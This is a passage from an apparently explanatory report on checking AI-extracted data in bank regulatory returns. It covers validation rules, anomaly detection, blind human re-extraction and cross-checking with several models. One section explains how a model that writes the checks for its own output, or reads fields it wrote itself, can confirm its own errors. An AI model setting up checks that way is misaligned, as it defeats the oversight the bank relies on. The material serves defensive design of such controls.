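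The four models agreed almost perfectly on deliberately clear cases, but they were not unanimous on 61% of the conditions in the regulatory text. Rhodes also reports Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.20 to 0.50 on the regulatory text and from 0.92 to 0.99 on the clear cases. GPT-4o labelled 41 of the 231 conditions decidable, while Llama labelled 145 decidable.

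Choosing the most cautious model doesn't solve the problem, because which model is most cautious depends on the text. On 73 conditions from the rules of an AI agent that handles credit, GPT-4o was the least cautious of the four models and called 71% of the conditions that require judgement decidable. These rules mention field names such as "customer_consent_logged", which makes them look like simple lookups.

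Accepting only conditions that all four models called decidable worked better on the regulatory text. Of the 33 conditions that qualified, 97% matched the reference labels, but they covered only about a fifth of the conditions labelled decidable. On the credit agent's rules, where the models tended to make the same mistake, only 83% matched. More detailed instructions made the models agree more often but did not make their answers reliable. On 71 conditions, the models were split under the less detailed instructions and unanimous under the more detailed ones. Their unanimous answer was right 57.7% of the time, while always answering "decidable" would have been right 74.6% of the time.

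Rhodes did have a person sort 53 whole FINRA rules. The person judged only 20 of them (38%) decidable, compared with 66% of the individual conditions. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since different labellers worked on different texts. But a smaller share of whole rules should be decidable, because code can settle a rule only if it can settle every condition in it. If two-thirds of conditions were decidable and a rule had three unrelated ones, the chance that all three were decidable would be about 30%. The models erred in the opposite direction here, classifying 45% to 85% of the decidable rules as needing judgement, which wastes effort but is safer than automating a rule that does need it.

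Rhodes is the only author, and he works for an AI company. The models he used are old, although a small reasoning model he added later labelled conditions decidable even more often. The finding that models disagree is the most reliable one, because it doesn't depend on reference labels. None of the text came from reporting instructions, which probably contain more arithmetic than the AI Act. A larger share of their conditions may therefore be decidable, but there seems to be no published count. A bank should ask someone who knows the instructions to decide which conditions are decidable, and it can use disagreement between models to find the ones that need the most thought.

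### When AI writes the rules that check its own output

Language models write code well, so a bank may want one to turn the instructions into validation rules. But a rule written this way may repeat the mistake it should catch. Suppose the model that put the loans to all 150 rental companies in item 9.a also writes the check for that line. It will probably require loans to rental or leasing companies to be in item 9.a. All 150 loans will then pass, and the bank will have what looks like a second piece of evidence for the wrong line.

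The same thing happens if the check reads something the AI system wrote. If the AI system marks which borrowers are "financial", a rule that those borrowers must be in item 9.a only confirms that the system was consistent. Rhodes requires checks to read only fields that the AI agent can't write. In the bank's case, these could be ledger balances or customer records that staff maintain.

Asking another model to approve the check isn't an adequate remedy. Rhodes had checks written for conditions from the AI Act and compared their results with a judge model's. He accepted 43 checks that met his strictest standard for agreement, and 79% of these were for conditions labelled decidable. For 16 of the 43, however, the judge had given the same answer in every case, so a check could agree with it without distinguishing between cases. Of the other 27, 67% were for conditions labelled decidable, hardly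 better than the 62% among all conditions on which the judge's answer varied.

Test cases with known answers are better evidence. Someone who knows the reporting instructions works out the right result for a number of cases before seeing the code, and the bank then runs the rule on them. For item 9.a, a few cases are enough to expose the mistake:

| Test case | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Rental company that provides no financing, in commercial and industrial loans | Pass |
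| The same company, in item 9.a | Fail |
| Private credit fund, in item 9.a | Pass |
| Borrower whose business nobody has recorded | Send to a person |

The model's rule would get the first two wrong. If the model had also written the expected results, it would probably have made the same mistake in them, and the rule would have passed the test.

Rules written by people need this kind of test too. In February 2025, Commerzbank sent the EBA a list of validation rules that it considered wrong. It said that a misplaced bracket in rule v1659_m made the formula add column 195 instead of subtracting it. Suppose the starting exposure is $1,000 million, a column that the formula halves contains $200 million, and column 195 contains $10 million. On Commerzbank's reading, the correct result is 1,000 − 100 − 10, or $890 million, but the rule as written requires $910 million. A test case with these numbers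 would have revealed the problem, but one with zero in column 195 would not, because both formulas then give the same answer. Test cases therefore need a non-zero amount in every column the rule uses.

Commerzbank also objected to a rule that counted an amount twice, and to others that could flag correct figures for one type of risk as errors. The EBA closed the question in June 2025 because it had already identified the issue. It reviews its rules every quarter, and the update in EBA (2026) again withdrew some because of inaccuracies or IT problems.

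Another useful test is to start with a correct return, change one value and see whether the return now fails the rule. If changing a value never affects the result, the rule isn't testing that value. Rhodes used a version of this test, together with several others, on 36 invented records. Of the conditions that passed all the tests, 85% were decidable, compared with 67% of the full set. He points out that a check can pass such tests and still cover only part of its rule, as happened with one obligation that had three clauses.

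Test cases also go out of date. Companies that adopted the Federal Reserve's revised loan definitions early would have needed new expected results from December 2025. Other changes can be harder to notice. Hawarey's *Measuring the machine-readable core of EU supervisory reporting* compared two releases of the EBA's framework and counted 4,699 rules, or 62.2% of the total, whose wording stayed the same while the meaning of at least one data point they use had changed. This is one person's analysis, and nobody seems to have checked it independently. But if it is roughly right, a bank that retests only the rules whose text has changed will miss most of the rules it needs to check.

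## Anomaly detection

The 150 misplaced rental-company loans pass the validation rules, but they raise item 9.a from $1.3 billion to $1.9 billion, and anyone who compared the line with earlier quarters would notice. Anomaly detection automates this comparison by flagging values that are unusual given past or comparable data. A flag, or alert, is only a reason to look more closely, because unusual values are often correct. The method can also miss errors, since wrong values often look ordinary.

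### Change from the last period

The simplest test only compares each figure with the same item in the previous return. Suppose item 9.a was $1,280 million on 31 December. The correct March figure, $1,300 million, is a rise of 1.6%, while the wrong one, $1,900 million, is a rise of 48%. A threshold of 20% would flag only the wrong figure.

A firm can choose a threshold by taking past returns it believes are correct and finding the percentage change that only, say, 2% of fields exceeded. It also needs a minimum amount, because small fields can show large percentage changes. A field that goes from $1,000 to $3,000, for example, has risen by 200%. For seasonal fields, the same quarter of the previous year is a better comparison.

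### The robust z-score

One earlier value can't show how much a field normally moves. The robust z-score uses several:

z = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

Here x is the new value and the median is the middle one of the earlier values. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of their distances from that median. The factor 0.6745 makes the result comparable to an ordinary z-score, which is the number of standard deviations from the mean. A common threshold is 3.5 in either direction.

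Suppose the bank reported these amounts in item 9.a over the last seven quarters, in millions of dollars: 1,210, 1,250, 1,230, 1,270, 1,240, 1,290 and 1,280.

1. The median is 1,250.
2. The distances from it are 40, 0, 20, 20, 10, 40 and 30, so the MAD is 20.
3. For the wrong value, z = 0.6745 × (1,900 − 1,250) / 20 = 21.9. For the correct value of 1,300, z is 1.7.

At a threshold of 3.5, the software flags any value more than about $104 million from the median.

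The robust score works better than an ordinary z-score when the history contains a mistake. If the bank had once reported 12,500 instead of 1,250, the mean of the seven values would be 2,860 and the standard deviation about 4,250. The wrong March value would then have an ordinary z-score of −0.2, which looks normal, but its robust score would still be 14.2.

Seven quarters is a short history. For a line that grows steadily, the formula works better on the changes between quarters than on the amounts. If more than half the earlier values are identical, the MAD is zero and the formula fails, so the firm has to set a minimum MAD.

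### Comparison with similar firms or contracts

A firm can also compare a value with others from the same period. The bank might compare the interest rate on Harlow's loan with the rates on its other loans of similar size and length, using the same robust z-score. This method needs enough similar contracts but no data from earlier periods.

A regression makes the comparison more precise by allowing for several differences at once. In *Enhancing data quality controls on money market transactional data*, Boscariol, Ferreira and Accornero describe one that the ECB runs daily on large banks' short-term unsecured deals. It predicts each deal's interest rate, relative to the ECB's policy rate, from the reporting bank, the other party's sector and location, the maturity and the amount. The software leaves each deal out of its own prediction, so that a badly wrong rate can't pull the prediction towards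 itself. It then ranks deals by how far their rates are from the predictions. The ECB investigates the few highest-ranking deals instead of using a fixed threshold.

Other models predict a range for each value and flag anything outside it. *Applying artificial intelligence to support regulatory reporting management* (Benedetto, Crestini and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model at the Banca d'Italia, Italy's central bank. The model sets a narrower range for banks with many past corrections. A firm could likewise narrow the range for types of document that its AI system has often misread.

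Supervisors can compare firms with each other, but most firms can't see their competitors' returns. American banks are an exception, because most of the Call Report is public.

### Isolation forests and autoencoders

A $950,000 loan and a borrower's monthly income of $6,000 may each be ordinary, but the combination is odd. Isolation forests and autoencoders can detect such combinations because they examine many fields together.

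An isolation forest measures how easily software can separate one record from the rest:

1. The software draws a random sample of records.
2. It picks a field at random, and a random value between the lowest and highest in that field.
3. It splits the sample at that value and repeats the process on each part until every record is alone.
4. It does this for many samples and averages the number of splits that each record needed.

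Unusual records take few splits to isolate. Suppose one loan has an interest rate of 9,999% by mistake, and the rest have rates between 5% and 50%. If the software splits the interest rates at a random value, that value has a more than 99% chance of falling between 50% and 9,999%, which isolates the incorrect loan immediately. The method needs many comparable records but no examples of known errors. The software flags records whose average number of splits is below a threshold, which the firm can set to produce as many alerts as it has time to check.

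An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record into a few numbers and then rebuilds the record from them. Those few numbers can't store every value separately, so the network relies on patterns that usually hold, such as loans and deposits growing together. It therefore rebuilds ordinary records well and unusual ones badly. The software flags values that differ greatly from their rebuilt versions, for instance those with the largest 0.1% of differences.

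In *Variational autoencoders for multivariate time series outlier detection*, Fajt Mayer, Quaratino and Cordero Romero (2024) trained a variational autoencoder on monthly balance sheets from about 2,850 banks. The model compresses 12 months of a bank's figures (1,896 values) into 19 numbers. One firm's returns contain far too little history to train such a model, though a large bank may have enough individual loans.

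### How many alerts a return produces

Suppose a detector finds 50% of errors and has a false-alarm rate of 2%. In the return with 10,000 fields, 100 of them wrong, it flags 50 wrong fields and 198 correct ones. Only about one alert in five is an error. In general:

share of alerts that are errors = D × E / (D × E + F × (1 − E))

D is the detection rate, E the error rate and F the false-alarm rate.

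Checking the 248 alerts at two minutes each takes a little over eight hours, compared with 333 hours for the whole return. If the reviewer recognises every flagged error, she finds half of the errors in about 2.5% of the time, but the other 50 remain in the return.

As the AI system improves, a smaller share of the alerts are errors. With ten wrong fields instead of 100, the same detector would flag five errors and about 200 correct fields, so only one alert in 41 would be an error. More tests also produce more false alarms. Five tests that each independently flagged 2% of correct fields would together flag about 950 of them.

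### What central banks have found

Central banks have tested these methods on data that firms had already checked and submitted, not on newly extracted AI output. The errors left in submitted data may be harder to find. For most of the tests, the researchers also reported only precision, the share of alerts that turned out to be errors. To measure the detection rate, they would have had to know about the errors that nobody flagged.

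The best result from live data comes from a pilot at the Brazilian central bank's credit registry, described in *Leveraging Machine Learning to Enhance Credit Data Quality* (Masunda, Peixoto and Pereira, 2025). The bank trained an isolation forest on more than 55 million loans that borrowers repay from their pay, using the interest rate, the term, the amount and the borrower's monthly income. The bank flagged 278 loans at nine institutions and got answers about 206. Of these, 179 (87%) contained errors and 27 were correct.

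Some errors were absurd, such as a loan term of 68 years and a monthly income of two trillion reais. A validation rule with an upper limit would have caught these too. Finding others required comparing fields, as with a loan of 957,425 reais to someone reported as earning 6,300 a month. Most false alarms were genuine loans that were very large or had gone to high earners. The bank then built a separate model for high earners, and precision rose to 97%. But the bank measured this on cases the institutions had already answered, so precision on new loans could be lower.

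Boscariol and colleagues compare anomaly detection methods at the ECB, using investigations between 2020 and 2023 in which banks confirmed whether flagged deals were wrong. Only 1.7% of the deals flagged by an isolation forest were wrong. The regression did best with 17%, followed by XGBoost, a method trained on past errors, with 15%. HDBSCAN, which looks for deals that don't belong to any cluster, had 6.3%.

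Much of the gap between 87% and 1.7% probably comes from how the two central banks chose their alerts. Brazil's central bank flagged only loans beyond a fixed threshold. The ECB's staff investigated the highest-scoring deals every day, up to two per method and four in total, even when nothing looked suspicious. Errors were also rare, at about 0.03% of the data used to train XGBoost. If that share is typical, about one in 3,300 randomly chosen deals would be wrong, and even the isolation forest found errors at about 50 times that rate.

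The share of the ECB's alerts that identified actual errors also changed over time. For the regression, it was more than half in the second and third quarters of 2023, then fell as banks improved their reporting and there were fewer errors to find. For XGBoost, it peaked at 37% in the second quarter of 2022 and then declined, for reasons the researchers were still investigating.

Benedetto and colleagues report an intermediate result from insurers' quarterly lists of assets. Each asset should keep the same identification code, so a model flagged assets that matched an earlier entry in sector, maturity, value and description but had a new code. In live use in 2022, about 60% of the flagged cases were errors.

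Fajt Mayer and colleagues did measure a detection rate, but only for errors they had planted themselves. The results depended heavily on the threshold:

| Share of values flagged | Alerts that were errors | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 94% |
| 0.65% | 98% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 12% |

The test behind the excellent-looking results in the middle row was easy, because the correct values differed from the previous month by at most 10%, while the planted errors were many times larger. A simple rule that flagged any change of more than 10% would probably have done about as well. The figures also imply that about 0.7% of the values were planted errors (the paper gives a lower share), so the best threshold flagged almost exactly as many values as there were errors, a number a firm wouldn't know. The comparison with the ECB's existing forecasting method is more useful, because both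 methods were tested on the same planted errors. On data from twelve countries, the existing method found 57% of the errors, with a precision of 15%, and took more than 16 hours. The autoencoder found 89%, with a precision of 95%, and took ten minutes.

An older test on real data shows that a more sensitive threshold can add mostly false alerts. Zambuto (2019), in *Quality checks on granular banking data*, predicted ranges for the number of debit cards that 213 Italian banks reported in each province. With a range that should contain 98% of values, the model flagged 373 values, and the banks corrected 289 of them. When Zambuto narrowed the range to 95%, the model flagged 116 more, but only 23 of these were errors. Overall precision was still 64%, although four out of five of the additional alerts were false.

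### Errors that look normal

No threshold catches a wrong value that is also plausible. If the AI system mistakes the $60 million facility limit for the principal, the robust z-score of item 9.a is 2.4, well below the threshold of 3.5. Among the individual loans, $60 million is large but not unusual.

Mistakes that have been there since the first return are even harder to detect, because they are part of the baseline. Suppose the system had put the rental-company loans in item 9.a from the start, making each of the seven earlier values $600 million too high. The median would be 1,850, the MAD would still be 20, and the wrong March value would score 1.7, as the correct value did before. If someone then fixed the mapping, the correct value of 1,300 would score −18.5 and trigger an alert.

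A repeated mistake also stops triggering alerts if nobody acts on the first one. The change from the previous period is large only when the mistake first appears. If the robust z-score always uses the last seven quarters, it will flag the line for about a year, until the wrong values outnumber the right ones.

### Correct values that look wrong

Real events can change a reported value as much as an error can. A bank that buys another bank's loans, for example, will report a sudden jump. Fajt Mayer and colleagues were working on a way to exclude alerts caused by mergers. The ECB's regression avoids a similar problem by measuring interest rates relative to the policy rate, so a general rise in rates doesn't make every deal look wrong.

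New products have no history, so a bank making its first loans to private credit funds can't calculate a robust z-score or a percentage change from zero. It can compare the loans with other lenders' or with its own loans to similar borrowers, but these may be poor matches. A revised definition causes the same problem for an existing line because the earlier values no longer measure quite the same thing. In these cases the bank should check the values against the contracts and reporting instructions instead of relying on the detector.

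### Testing the explanation of an alert

When the Banca d'Italia finds an anomaly, it asks the reporting bank about the data, and the bank either revises or confirms them (Zambuto, Arcuti and colleagues, *Application of classification algorithms for the assessment of confirmation to quality remarks*). A firm's own reviewer faces the same choice. Even a specific explanation for an anomaly can be wrong.

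Suppose the reviewer attributes the $620 million rise in item 9.a to the Federal Reserve's revised loan definitions. She lists the loans that moved and finds 150 of them, worth $600 million, which leaves $20 million of ordinary growth. Commercial and industrial loans have also fallen by $600 million. Both findings fit her explanation, but she would see the same figures if the AI system had misapplied the definitions.

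She needs evidence that would differ if her explanation were false. Here, that evidence is the new definition and one borrower's business. One company that rents out machinery and provides no financing is enough to show that the loans don't belong there.

Some explanations can only be tested later. If the reviewer says that a credit fund borrowed $300 million for a few weeks, the balance should fall by the next return. The firm can record this expectation and check it then.

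Software can help judge explanations, but it may repeat people's mistakes. In 2021, Zambuto and colleagues trained a model to accept or reject banks' explanations as the central bank's staff would. According to Benedetto and colleagues, it performed about as well as the staff and sometimes better. But because it learned from staff decisions, it may also have learned to accept explanations that the staff had wrongly accepted. *Enhancing anomaly detection in financial markets with an LLM-based multi-agent framework* (2025) describes AI agents that take over checking alerts on market data. Such an agent might misread the definition for item 9.a just as the extraction system had.

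### Why people start to dismiss alerts

With 198 false alarms among 248 alerts, someone who dismisses every alert unread is right about 80% of the time. A reviewer who sees the same correct fields flagged every quarter will learn this quickly. If she properly checks only a random half of the alerts, the share of errors caught falls from the detector's 50% to 25%.

Central banks take this risk seriously. Benedetto and colleagues warn that too many alerts may desensitise banks, and Masunda and colleagues say that false alarms undermine the credibility of the process. Fajt Mayer and colleagues chose a threshold that favoured precision to spare the staff who check alerts. This evidence comes from practical experience and design decisions, and there seems to be no published experiment on how quickly reviewers of returns begin to ignore alerts. However, the experiments on rare errors described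 earlier make the effect likely.

The obvious remedy is a stricter threshold, at the cost of missing more errors. A better one, when the false alarms have a common cause, is to compare like with like, as the Brazilian central bank did by separating high earners. A firm can also record how many of each test's alerts were errors, and then adjust or drop tests that produce only false alarms. (How to rank the remaining alerts against other fields that need review is a separate question, discussed later.)

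The ECB's system also removes an alert if the deal closely resembles past deals that turned out to be correct. This spares people from rechecking the same harmless oddity, but it makes a wrongly accepted explanation more harmful. If in March the reviewer attributes the anomaly to the revised definitions and nobody tests her explanation, a similar filter could remove the alert on item 9.a in June, and with it the best chance of finding the 150 misplaced loans.

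## Independent extraction by a second person

The $60 million facility limit in the Harlow record is in the right format and isn't unusual enough to trigger an alert, so someone has to check the loan agreement to find the mistake. A reviewer can compare the 60,000,000 on the screen with the agreement, which researchers call visual checking. In independent extraction, she reads the agreement without seeing the AI system's value and enters her own, and software compares the two.

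People's judgements tend to stay close to the first answer they see, an effect known as anchoring. A reviewer who sees 60,000,000 will probably search the agreement for that number, find it in the clause on the facility limit, and move on. If she doesn't know the system's answer, she has to look for the principal, which takes her to the clause that states $40,000,000. She also can't approve the field without reading anything, because there is no value to approve. Software then finds every mismatch between her answer and the system's, however tired she is, so an error gets through only if she makes the same mistake as the system.

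### Experiments on data entry

The best evidence for this method comes from people typing data from paper forms. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to three ways of entering 30 data sheets. One group typed everything once, another typed it once and then compared the screen with the sheets, and the third typed it twice and corrected the mismatches that software found. Visual checking left about 31 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than typing the data once with no check.

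The ratio is so large partly because double entry left almost no errors. *Check It* (Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues, 2011) gives absolute numbers from a small experiment that more closely resembles the review of AI output. The researchers typed 680 entries, some deliberately wrong, and asked 38 students to find the mistakes. Students who checked by eye left 12.4 errors on average, while those who typed the data again left 0.5.

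The checkers in both experiments were students, but *A comparison of error detection rates* (Kawado, Hinotsu and colleagues, 2003) used real clinical forms from a Japanese kidney transplant registry. Two operators typed 560 forms with 104,720 fields and made 358 errors, an error rate of 0.34%. The researchers then compared double entry with reading aloud, in which one operator reads out the typed data while another checks it against the original form. They tried each method with the operator who had typed the form and with a different one.

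| Detection rate | Typed again | Read aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Different operator | 88.3% | 59.5% |
| Same operator | 69.0% | 39.9% |

Double entry, in which the data are typed a second time, raised the detection rate by about 29 percentage points, whether the same operator or a different one did it. Using a different operator raised the rate by about 20 points, whichever method they used. Double entry by a different operator left about 42 of the 358 errors undetected, while the worst combination left about 215. Double entry took longer, 74.8 hours compared with 57.9.

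Errors were rarer in these forms than in the illustrative return, but the second typist found most of them. That makes sense, because someone copying a form isn't searching for errors and so can't give up the search early.

Double entry can fail when someone corrects mismatches between the two entries. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) had 412 students check 20 sheets with planted errors. Double entry was again the most accurate method, but whenever students using it left an error, they had made the two entries match each other instead of the original sheet. Sometimes this put a new error into the data. Barchard and colleagues suggest having a new person settle the mismatches.

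### Why returns are harder than forms

A typist copying a form doesn't have to interpret it. The operators in Kawado's experiment spent less than three seconds per field, which would not be enough time to find the right clause in a credit agreement, let alone apply a reporting instruction.

*Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled error rates from studies published between 1978 and 2008. When one person typed data from a structured form, 0.29% of fields were wrong, and double entry reduced this to 0.14%. When people had to find the data in patients' medical records, 6.57% were wrong. Few of the studies were controlled comparisons, but the difference between typing data and finding it is large enough to take seriously.

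A second person's own errors also create false alarms, which someone has to settle. Suppose she re-extracts the illustrative return, in which the AI system got 100 of 10,000 fields wrong, and disagrees with the system on all 100. If she errs on 0.29% of the other 9,900 fields, she adds 29 disagreements in which the AI was right. If she errs on 6.57%, she adds about 650, and only 13% of all the disagreements are AI errors.

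For very simple fields, adding a second person may be no more accurate than automatic scanning. *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms* (Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen, 2012) compared ways of reading 21,608 tick-box fields from patient questionnaires. A single typist made eight errors, while double entry and automatic scanning each produced one.

The advantage of working independently also shrinks when people extract data from published articles. In *A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (2019), 26 pairs each extracted data from six medical articles. For two articles, one person extracted the data and the other verified them. For two more, they did the same with software that linked each value to its place in the article. For the other two, both people extracted the data separately and then settled their differences.

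| Method | Errors |
|---|---|
| Extraction, then verification | 16% |
| Extraction, then verification with linked passages | 17% |
| Two independent extractions | 15% |

Independent extraction took about an hour longer per article than ordinary verification, and the researchers concluded that it may be necessary only for complex items. This is the strongest evidence against re-extracting everything. But the first extractor made many mistakes, so the verifiers had good reason to stay alert. A reviewer who sees an AI system get 99 of every 100 fields right has much less reason to, so hiding the system's answers from her may help more, though nobody seems to have tested this.

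*Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* describes an earlier experiment by Buscemi and colleagues that was more favourable to independent extraction. Using data from 30 medical trials, two independent extractors made fewer errors than one extractor with a verifier, a difference of 21.7%, but took 49 minutes longer on average. Small errors in individual trials had little effect on the combined results of the medical reviews, though. They can matter more in a regulatory return, where one misplaced loan can be a large part of a line.

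### Trained people still disagree

Independent extraction exposes a misunderstanding only if the two extractors don't share it. Goldberg, Niemierko and Turchin (2008), in *Analysis of Data Errors in Clinical Research Databases*, found that double entry caught misinterpretations of the source as well as typing mistakes. But suppose the second person mistakenly thinks that "leasing and non-real estate rental" covers every rental company. She puts Harlow in item 9.a, as the AI system did, and the software reports no problem. Such errors are correlated, meaning that two checkers make them on the same fields more often than they would by chance.

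For *Core open science practices in major medical journals* (Vinatier, Freyermuth and colleagues, 2026), three master's students practised on ten articles and then recorded whether each of 303 articles followed certain research practices, such as sharing data. Two people extracted every item independently, and an expert settled their disagreements. After language models had done the same work, the expert rechecked selected cases in which a model's answer differed from the human one. He found that the human answer was wrong in 21 of 66 cases on data sharing, 10 of 60 on reporting guidelines and 10 of 55 on registration.

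The expert looked only at cases in which the model disagreed, so these shares are not overall error rates. But at least 21 of the 303 answers on data sharing, about 7%, were wrong after two extractions and an expert decision. The researchers attributed many of the corrections to disagreement over definitions. For example, an article that offers its data on request counts as sharing under one definition but not under another. Terms in reporting instructions, such as "nondepository financial institution", cause the same problem.

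Errors also remain in numerical data after a second person extracts it. In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, Tang, Wang and colleagues had 100 people extract counts of side effects from medical trials and then cross-check their work. The error rate per study fell from 65% to 45% for trials of drugs and from 60% to 40% for other treatments. They suggest a third extraction, which would help with scattered errors but not with a definition that all three people misread.

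Yet a second independent opinion can also help a great deal with judgements. In *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, volunteers read summaries of studies and decided which were relevant to a medical review. A single reviewer missed 13% of the relevant studies, while two reviewers together missed about 3%. If their mistakes had been completely independent, two reviewers would have missed 13% of 13%, or 1.7%, so their errors can't have been strongly correlated. However, the share of irrelevant studies that they correctly rejected fell from 79% to 69%.

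### Why a second approval adds less

Many firms already have two people sign off a value, but the second person usually sees that the first has approved it. Before she looks at the agreement, she already has the system's answer and her colleague's approval as reasons to accept the value. She may also feel less responsible because she would share the blame for a mistake.

In the document-checking experiment described earlier, second checkers were less careful only when the first checker was highly reliable. That is likely to be the case when an AI system and a competent reviewer have already gone through a return.

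Hospitals have long relied on two people to check medicines. *Double checking medicines* (2008) analysed 991 reports of drug errors at a hospital in northern England, along with interviews with 40 health professionals. Errors occurred despite double checks, and staff described deferring to senior colleagues, feeling less responsible, checking without thinking and running out of time. The reports don't show how many errors double checks prevented, and interviews can't establish what caused the failures. Still, all four problems could easily arise in the last week before a filing date.

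A second look has some value, since the pairs in the image-search experiments described earlier still did better than people working alone. The practical question is how many more errors the second reviewer misses when shown the first approval.

Suppose the first reviewer finds 70 of the 100 errors in the illustrative return. A second approver who finds 30% of the remaining 30 leaves 21 errors, while a blind extractor who finds 80% of them leaves six. These detection rates are invented, and 80% could be too high, because the errors that survive the first review are probably the hardest to find. But the blind extractor can't defer to a colleague's answer that she hasn't seen. She could still be careless if she expects someone else to catch her mistakes, so the firm should record how often each person is wrong.

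### A workable procedure

Independent extraction is most useful for fields that matter to the return, that other checks can't confirm, and that the AI system is likely to get wrong. It is well suited to the maturity date in a 137-page agreement with several amendments, but not to the currency or to an outstanding balance that the bank can match to an independently kept ledger.

For mapping, the firm can check a few loans from each rule instead of re-extracting them all. Three of the 150 rental companies would be enough to reveal the misapplied definition, if the second person reads the definition correctly. She should record the facts behind her choice, such as whether the company provides financing, because a disagreement over a fact needs a different remedy from one over a definition.

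The screen should show her the whole agreement, the field's definition and the current reporting instructions. It should hide:

- the AI system's value, explanation and confidence score
- the passage that the system cited
- the value in the previous return
- any earlier reviewer's decision or comment

The second person takes longer when the cited passage is hidden, but if the screen opened at the clause on the facility limit, she could make the same mistake as the system. Showing her last quarter's value could also mislead her if that value was wrong. She needs to be able to answer "not found" or "unclear"; otherwise she may guess.

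Before comparing the answers, software should convert both to the same format, so that "$40 million" and 40000000 count as a match. It should send any remaining disagreement to a third person, who sees both answers and the supporting passages but is not told which answer came from the AI system. She should find the right value in the agreement and may reject both answers.

This third person doesn't have to be the most senior. *Does level of experience matter when abstracting data for systematic reviews?*, by E, Saldanha and colleagues, set out to compare extractors who had written at least three medical reviews with those who had written fewer, using data from the trial with 26 pairs. The full analysis, published in 2020, concluded that settling disagreements reduced errors more than experience did. But disagreements over the instructions should go to whoever decides how the firm interprets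 them.

The third person should record both answers, the final value, the evidence for it and the reason for the disagreement. The reason determines what else the firm has to do.

| Reason | Example | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Slip by the second person | She typed 4,000,000 instead of 40,000,000 | Keep the AI system's value |
| Wrong passage | The system used the facility limit | Correct the value and check other agreements that have a facility limit |
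| Unclear source | Two amendments give different maturity dates | Ask the lending team which one is in force |
| Different reading of a definition | One answer is item 9.a, the other commercial and industrial loans | Decide on the reading, change the rule and remap every loan it affects |

Without a recorded reason, the firm might correct Harlow's loan and leave the other 149 on the wrong line.

### The cost of 10,000 fields and of 500

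The medical trial gives a low estimate of how long a second extraction takes. Saldanha, Smith and colleagues report in *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy* that two independent extractions took 142 minutes per study, including the time to settle disagreements, for a median of 121 items. That is about 70 seconds an item, or 35 seconds for each extraction. At this speed, a second extraction would take 97 hours for 10,000 fields and about five hours for 500.

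Credit agreements are much longer than medical articles, and the second person also has to read the reporting instructions, so three minutes a field is a safer assumption. The next table also assumes that she finds 80% of the AI system's errors and gets 3% of the other fields wrong herself, and that each disagreement takes five minutes to settle. The firm chose the 500 fields because they are likely to be wrong, and 25 of them (5%) are wrong.

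| | All 10,000 fields | 500 chosen fields |
|---|---|---|
| Second extraction | 500 hours | 25 hours |
| Disagreements | 377 | 34 |
| Time to settle them | 31 hours | 3 hours |
| Total time | 531 hours | 28 hours |
| AI errors found | 80 | 20 |
| Time per error found | 6.6 hours | 1.4 hours |

Re-extracting the whole return would occupy nine people for the ten working days before filing. One person could do the 500 fields in a week, but 80 of the return's 100 errors would remain for other checks to find. (A second AI model could re-extract far more fields for much less money, though it may repeat the first one's mistakes.)

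Checking selected fields takes less time per error found only if the firm chooses fields that are more likely to be wrong. If it picked 500 at random, only about five would be wrong and the second person would find four of them, at 6.6 hours each, the same as in the full return. The time also depends on how many documents the fields come from. Ten fields from each of 50 agreements would take much less reading than one field from each of 500, because she would have fewer agreements to find her way around.

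## Cross-checking with several models

A second AI model can re-extract a whole return for far less than a second person would cost. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) paid $3.22 in total for two models to extract 384 fields each from medical articles. At the same price and speed, 10,000 fields would cost about $42 per model and take 12 to 16 hours, though credit agreements are longer and would cost more. But a second model won't catch an error that it also makes.

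### Three ways to combine models

| | What the models receive | What they produce | What happens when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind extraction | Each model gets the documents and field definitions but not the other's answers | Two values for each field, which code compares | The field goes to a person |
| Model review | The reviewing model gets the documents, the definitions and the first model's values | A list of values it considers wrong, with reasons | A person decides, or the first model tries again |
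| Voting | Several models, or several runs of one model, get the same documents and definitions | The most common value and its number of votes | The majority wins, though a firm can send split votes to a person |

Blind extraction is the machine version of re-extraction by a second person. Model review is like visual checking and has a similar weakness, because the reviewing model is given the first answer.

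Voting needs the least human work, but it can discard the right answer. If two of three models mistake the $60 million facility limit for the principal, the system files $60 million, and nobody sees the third model's correct answer of $40 million.

A firm could also have another model settle disagreements. In *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student evaluations of teaching, two models assessed each study blindly and disagreed on 9.5% of 15,998 items. A third model decided many of the disputed items, but it could see both earlier answers. The researchers don't claim that two models are equivalent to two human extractors. If models disagreed at the same rate on a return with 10,000 fields, a person would have 950 fields to settle, which would take about 79 hours at five minutes each.

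Ferguson and colleagues sorted disagreements by cause when they built the answer key for their extraction test. Two AI agents inspected each document and classified each disagreement as an unclear definition, a model's mistake or unresolved. A person reviewed every disagreement except those that both agents confidently attributed to a model's mistake. When a definition was unclear, the researchers reworded it and ran the extraction again. The same method would suit regulatory returns.

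Like the human re-extraction procedure described earlier, the software in *QuanReview* (2026) hides from the person settling a disagreement which value came from a model. It also shows the two values in random order.

### How many errors pass as agreement

Suppose two models extract the same 10,000 fields without seeing each other's output, and each gets 100 wrong. Suppose also that the second model is wrong on 30% of the fields the first got wrong, and that when both are wrong, they give the same value 60% of the time. These figures are assumptions, not measurements from returns.

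1. Both models are wrong on 30 fields.
2. On 18 of these, they give the same wrong value, so the code finds a match and lets the error through.
3. On the other 12, they give different wrong values, so the field goes to a person.
4. Each model is also wrong on 70 fields that the other got right, which adds 140 disagreements.
5. In total, 152 fields go to a person.

If she settles all 152 correctly, the residual error rate falls from 1% to 0.18%. At five minutes a field, the work takes less than 13 hours. In the earlier example, a second person spent 531 hours on re-extraction and found 80 errors, two fewer than here.

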